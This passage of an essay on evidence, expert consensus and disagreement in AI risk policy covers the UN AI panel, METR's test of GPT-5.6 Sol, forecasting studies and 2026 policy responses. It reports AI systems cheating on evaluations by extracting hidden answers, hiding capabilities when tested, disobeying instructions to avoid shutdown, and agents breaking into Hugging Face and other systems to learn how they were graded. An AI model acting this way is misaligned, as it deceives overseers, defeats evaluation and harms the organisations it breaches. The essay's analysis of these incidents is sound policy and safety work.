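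Collins and Evans's distinction between expertise and political rights is useful here. Tigrinya speakers should help judge translations because they know the language. Everybody has a claim to help decide how much risk of losing control of AI is acceptable, whether or not they know anything about the technology, because everybody would bear that risk.

### The case for more consensus

Some people think AI needs more of what the IPCC does. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) calls expert consensus a critical component of international cooperation on new technologies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the launch of the UN panel's report, saying "The science is here" and telling governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). His position is the modest version of the linear model, because he left the decision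 about what to do with the science to "all of us".

He also says, on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." This remark is harder to defend, because governments agreed to halve CFC use before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole.

The most detailed proposal is *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani 2025). NeurIPS is a yearly AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Rishi Bommasani, who later helped write the 2026 Safety Report, distinguishes generating evidence, which researchers do, and synthesising it, which reports such as Bengio's do, from helping scientists form a consensus. He wrote before the UN panel existed, and thought that nobody was doing this last task and that somebody should.

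He suggests that NeurIPS try three inexpensive experiments: a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He would also borrow the IPCC's practice of reaching agreement by reasoning instead of voting, and its standard terms for uncertainty. By contrast, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed that the UN panel have an advisory council that could amend the wording by a two-thirds majority. A vote would show how many people disagreed, but it could also let a majority overrule the scientists on a question of fact.

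Bommasani chose two topics to start with: which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a law to depend on, and how to decide which models a law should cover. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for instance, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and researchers disagree about whether the amount of computation is a good guide to danger. Both topics are sensible choices because they depend heavily on technical knowledge, and Bommasani treats how much burden to put on companies as a political question.

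His answer to the objection that AI researchers are too divided is that climate scientists were once divided too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure things. This is plausible for his two topics. He also admits that panels seeking consensus can play down extreme outcomes, as the IPCC did with rapid ice loss in 2007, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

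NeurIPS would have its own difficulties. It depends heavily on money from the AI industry, though Bommasani thinks it can manage the resulting conflicts of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Its members could also say much more about whether a test measures what it should than about jobs or schools.

### Where AI differs from the climate

The IPCC's methods may not transfer well to AI. Physicists can calculate roughly how much heat carbon dioxide traps without using temperature records. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a larger or differently trained model will do, so they rely heavily on tests and trends.

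For example, the UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a system can now do a task that takes a person one hour, systems in two years could do one that takes about 11 hours at the slower rate or 64 hours at the faster rate. These estimates differ by a factor of almost six, and both assume that the trend continues. By comparison, the top of the range for climate sensitivity that lasted from 1979 to 2001 was three times the bottom. Bengio and colleagues rule out very little for 2030, since they think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by then.

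The companies under assessment also hold much of the evidence. AI companies designed most of the current safety tests, and the UN panel says that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Oil companies, by contrast, never controlled the world's temperature measurements. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable new models in 2025. Oweke adds that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

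Tucker and colleagues say the panel warns about developers testing their own products but relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel could answer that little other evidence exists, but it could still state beside each figure who produced it and whether anyone had checked it, much as in a NUSAP pedigree. At Yucca Mountain, the estimates changed once outsiders could demand a tunnel. The equivalent for AI would be direct access to the models.

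Some AI systems can also tell when someone is testing them, and the panel warns that a system might then hide what it can do. Glaciologists don't have this problem, because measuring ice doesn't change how fast it melts.

AI also changes faster than panels can write about it. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. The UN panel plans a report every year, with briefs in between, but even that may be too slow. Its July report described AI systems disobeying safety instructions to avoid being shut down "in laboratory settings". Less than 12 weeks later, the panel was describing dangerous behaviour in what Bengio called "a real system, not a laboratory".

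Working faster leaves less time for checking. Oweke says the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version". That brief is careful in one respect, since it neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

On the day the brief came out, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Diplomats usually need weeks to agree on such a text, so they probably settled most of it before they could read the panel's findings.

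## Evidence, disagreement and delay in AI risk policy

When 22 countries called for human control of AI in September 2026, experts still disagreed about how dangerous AI is. One possible explanation is what Sarewitz calls an excess of objectivity, in which each side draws on its own valid facts. Another is that nobody has enough facts. More research helps if evidence is lacking, but if each side already has plenty, it may only give them more arguments.

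### One test, three results

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit research group, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's *50% time horizon*. A time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person ten hours. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

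GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
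| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the four attempts that involved cheating are left out.

Statistics alone can't settle which rule is right, because people want the number for different purposes. A company that wants software written properly needs to know what the model can do within the rules. Someone who guards a computer network may care more about what it can do by breaking them. The choice also affects which mistake is more likely. Counting cheating as failure could hide an ability the model has, while counting it as success could credit the model with weeks of programming when it had only found the answer. Douglas's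 pathologists faced a similar choice with ambiguous slides of rat liver.

That fits Sarewitz's view that people with different concerns need different facts. But his oceanographers and biologists drew on separate sciences, whereas METR's three results come from a single set of attempts. Once METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no results for several of the most informative long tasks. So little data remained that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The problem is mainly a lack of evidence, since longer tasks that are harder to cheat on would help.

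METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

METR also found the cheating reassuring in one way. The model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI reported incidents of its own, which suggested that the company would notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, in case the model had learned to hide it. That worry is reasonable, but it means that the amount of cheating can't show that a model is safe. METR thought outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to judge whether it is. In this case, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

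### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested whether discussion brings people closer together on AI risk. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 participants, who were either experts or *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of prediction. The two groups disagreed widely about AI, so in April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly and asked them to find out why. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the findings, and a journal later published the study as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

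| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
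| When AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was METR or a similar group discovering that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them.

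The researchers traced much of the disagreement to broader worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a cleverer species has often wiped out others, as people did with many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust a long chain of theoretical argument, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

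This is evidence against claim 3 (that disagreement narrows as uncertainty falls), or at least against the hope that sharing evidence is enough. It also doesn't fit Pielke's contrast between tornadoes and abortion. Nobody in the study wanted a catastrophe. The participants disagreed about what would happen, so Sarewitz's advice to settle values first would not have helped them much.

The institute chose the participants because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy (the institute's funder) and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the participants who were concerned about AI risk. The study therefore can't show how divided experts are in general.

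Some of the 2022 predictions can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. The experts' better forecast here does not show that they are also right about catastrophe, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, had no significant relation to how worried they were about the long run.

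The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, found more agreement about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

The survey also asked how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if by then it could match the best people at mental and physical work. This is more encouraging for claim 3 than the 2023 study, because everyone will be able to see how fast AI has progressed by 2030. But people who agreed about the pace of progress would still have to agree about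 what it meant.

Other surveys report much higher probabilities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 272 experts considered 24 risks and judged 18 of them each more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The median expert in the institute's survey gave only 1 per cent for the same year, even with rapid progress. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. The MIT study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or vast damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, whereas the institute's survey required more than 800 million deaths. A minister who saw only the percentages might think the experts contradicted each other.

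### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what the International AI Safety Report calls an *evidence dilemma*, because AI can change faster than researchers can study its effects. If governments act early, they may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, and these can be hard to remove. If they wait for strong evidence, they may leave people unprotected against serious harm, perhaps until it is too late to prevent it.

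Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI makes that evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also find it easier to measure how a model performs on a test than how it affects society, and many have taken industry money. A government that waits for this research before acting will tend to miss dangers that companies hide or researchers neglect.

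Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They print three quotations that are hard to tell apart with the subjects removed, and ask readers to guess which is about AI. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill.

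But the makers of saccharin could have written much the same, and later research supported them. The strongest evidence against the tobacco companies was their own memos, which showed that they wanted doubt whatever the facts were. Casper and colleagues have no comparable evidence for AI, and they warn readers against assuming that everyone who asks for evidence thinks alike. They report that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had not disclosed ties to companies. The article later carried a note that some affiliations were missing, without listing them. These omissions are a good reason to want disclosure, but they don't make the article wrong.

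They propose treating a lack of evidence as a reason to adopt rules that produce evidence. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registering models, having outsiders assess them and protecting whistleblowers. Companies would have to reveal what they are doing but would not be forbidden to build anything, so the rules should cost much less than a ban if the danger turns out to be small.

### The case for waiting

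People who want evidence first are mostly worried about rules that are expensive or hard to undo. The 2024 article proposed a high standard of proof only for "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, a technology investor, wanted governments to find out first how much risk AI *adds* beyond that of existing computer systems. If a criminal could already find the same instructions with a search engine, restricting a chatbot would burden honest users without protecting anyone.

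In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, several of whom wrote the earlier article, argued in *Science* that governments should also adopt policies that generate evidence. Casper and colleagues recommend something similar, so the two groups now disagree mainly about how much evidence should come before stricter rules.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. They first made the argument in 2024 and republished it in 2026 in their newsletter, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate:

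- *Past cases.* An insurer can count car accidents. Nothing like human extinction from AI has happened before, and earlier extinctions of animals say little about whether people will lose control of a machine.
- *Theory.* Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike partly from physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- *Judgement.* Forecasters can simply give the number that seems right to them, but then it is a guess, and a percentage makes it look more rigorous than it is.

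Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation. For example, restricting open models would harm companies and researchers who use them, and a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent is a weak explanation for doing so. The two writers do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says she thinks the forecasts differ so much because "we are clueless". CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* offers a way to express this uncertainty as a range. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides you haven't seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Giving both figures is more honest than choosing one number between them.

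A government may also be able to act without knowing which probability estimate is right. Under the rule in the earlier invented example, a precaution that costs a thousandth of the harm and prevents it entirely is worth taking if the probability of harm is above 0.001. The sceptics of 2023 put the probability at 0.0012 and the concerned group put it at 0.2, so both should accept the precaution. If it prevented only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 0.01 and the sceptics should reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that nobody knows whether 0.0012 is right to within a factor of ten. Their objection is therefore strongest against costly measures, such as a ban on open models, and weaker against rules that mostly require companies to report what they know.

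Deciding not to act also involves guesswork, because it assumes that the risk is low enough to ignore. In *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. The group expects AI to advance very quickly.

### Lessons from tobacco and energy

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the state's AI safety bill in 2024, saying that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. He then asked three academics how the state should proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used "evidence" more broadly than the bill's opponents had. It included simulations, history and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, because the science of testing AI was still immature. A state that accepted only past harms as evidence could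 never prevent a new one.

The California report draws on the histories of consumer products such as tobacco and of the energy industry, where companies knew more than the public. Tobacco companies had their own research on the harm from smoking, and Exxon's scientists were forecasting global warming fairly accurately by the early 1980s. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should "trust but verify", using companies' expertise but having outsiders check their claims. They recommended published safety information, legal protection for whistleblowers and independent testers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

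This use of the tobacco story is better than the guessing game with quotations because it doesn't require proof that AI companies are dishonest. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Companies can also influence regulators by supplying more technical material than others can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments to American federal agencies about AI. Contrary to the theory, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. About half the research each group cited had not been peer reviewed.

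Tran and colleagues conclude that comments *alone* don't give companies a way to control regulators through information. They used software to extract and count citations, which doesn't show whether a source was any good or whether an official took notice of it. A company may not need to cite a study if it can speak to the official directly, or if it funded the study that a university cites. The researchers also excluded 10,452 attachments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals, because such comments rarely contain much of substance. Funtowicz and Ravetz would have looked in those attachments for the "extended facts" that experts overlook.

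### After the break-ins

Less than three weeks after METR published its results, Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had hacked it. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, hundreds of agents did this to learn how an evaluation was grading them. METR had seen a milder form of this behaviour and, under its usual rule, scored it as failure. METR's confidence that OpenAI would notice serious trouble also looks too high, since Hugging Face raised the alarm first.

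Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports further incidents, in which AI agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia during the year. The sceptics of 2023 had asked for this kind of demonstration, although breaking into computer systems is not the same as an agent copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

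Narayanan and Kapoor describe two common reactions and offer a third that combines them. The computer scientist Cal Newport gives another in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*.

| | What went wrong | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | Companies can't reliably train agents to behave well, and this will get harder | Slow down and work on training |
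| Cybersecurity specialists | OpenAI neglected basic precautions | Use the precautions |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Mainly poor security, but known precautions won't be enough for better agents | Make companies liable and invest in outside controls on agents |
| Newport | Companies are being reckless in pursuit of an imaginary superintelligence | Intervene, because they won't reform themselves |

Nobody in the table disputes that the break-ins happened. People's conclusions often matched their profession, as Sarewitz would expect. But the safety researchers and the security specialists are both asking how to prevent the next break-in, so evidence could help decide between them. If companies adopted the standard precautions and agents kept escaping, the security specialists would have to reconsider their view.

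Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still hold their general view that AI is a normal technology whose dangers will become visible before they become catastrophic. They think that summer's events support this view, since the agents were clumsy, did limited harm and caused an outcry. In their original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*, they said that they were stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, which may help explain why the events of one summer did not change their view.

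Others have changed their views less. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, still calls extinction a "made-up risk" in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, and compares it to an alien landing. The writer and technology investor Ramez Naam thinks the greatest danger is that a few people will control AI, so he wants it spread widely, including through open models. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) says he would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself posed a material risk of extinction. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a major terrorist attack using AI would probably involve either an open model or a poorly protected closed one. Naam and Casper could agree about every security breach and still disagree about open models, because Naam mostly fears concentrated power and Casper mostly fears misuse.

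The companies' response doesn't fit the tobacco pattern very well. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, and in September OpenAI said it would pause training of its most advanced models. Anthropic told potential investors that AI could threaten humanity's existence. But by November both companies had released new models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public. Véliz suspects that some of the warnings are partly marketing. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz answers that the companies discourage their own staff from talking about the danger, which would make little sense if the warnings were marketing. Whatever their motives, companies that admit a danger and carry on are not doing so for lack of evidence. They can also argue, as countries did about emissions, that stopping alone would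 achieve little.

Governments had begun to act before the break-ins. On 12 June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. That summer a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes it as a national version of state laws that require safety plans and incident reports, with a new power to order emergency shutdowns. It would also permanently override state rules, and it sets no limit on how much catastrophic risk a company may create. Its main provisions would therefore produce evidence, which both Casper's side and Bommasani's had asked for.

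Public opinion seems to have shifted too. Mowshowitz cites a poll in which 64 per cent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act immediately. This agreement between parties contrasts with the split over climate change, though voters ranked AI only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance.

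The clearest agreement is about letting outsiders check what companies do. The break-ins can't explain all of this agreement, because Kapoor and people from the AI Futures Project had already endorsed transparency and independent audits in Kapoor (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. This supports the Hartwell Paper's advice to look for measures that people can accept for different reasons. Newport, for example, wants intervention despite not believing in superintelligence.

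It is harder to tell whether the break-ins changed experts' estimates of catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that a new set of automated forecasts puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 below 0.5 per cent, but there is no earlier figure from the same system for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey on 10 June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If it asked the same people the same questions again, it could measure how much the summer's events had changed their estimates.
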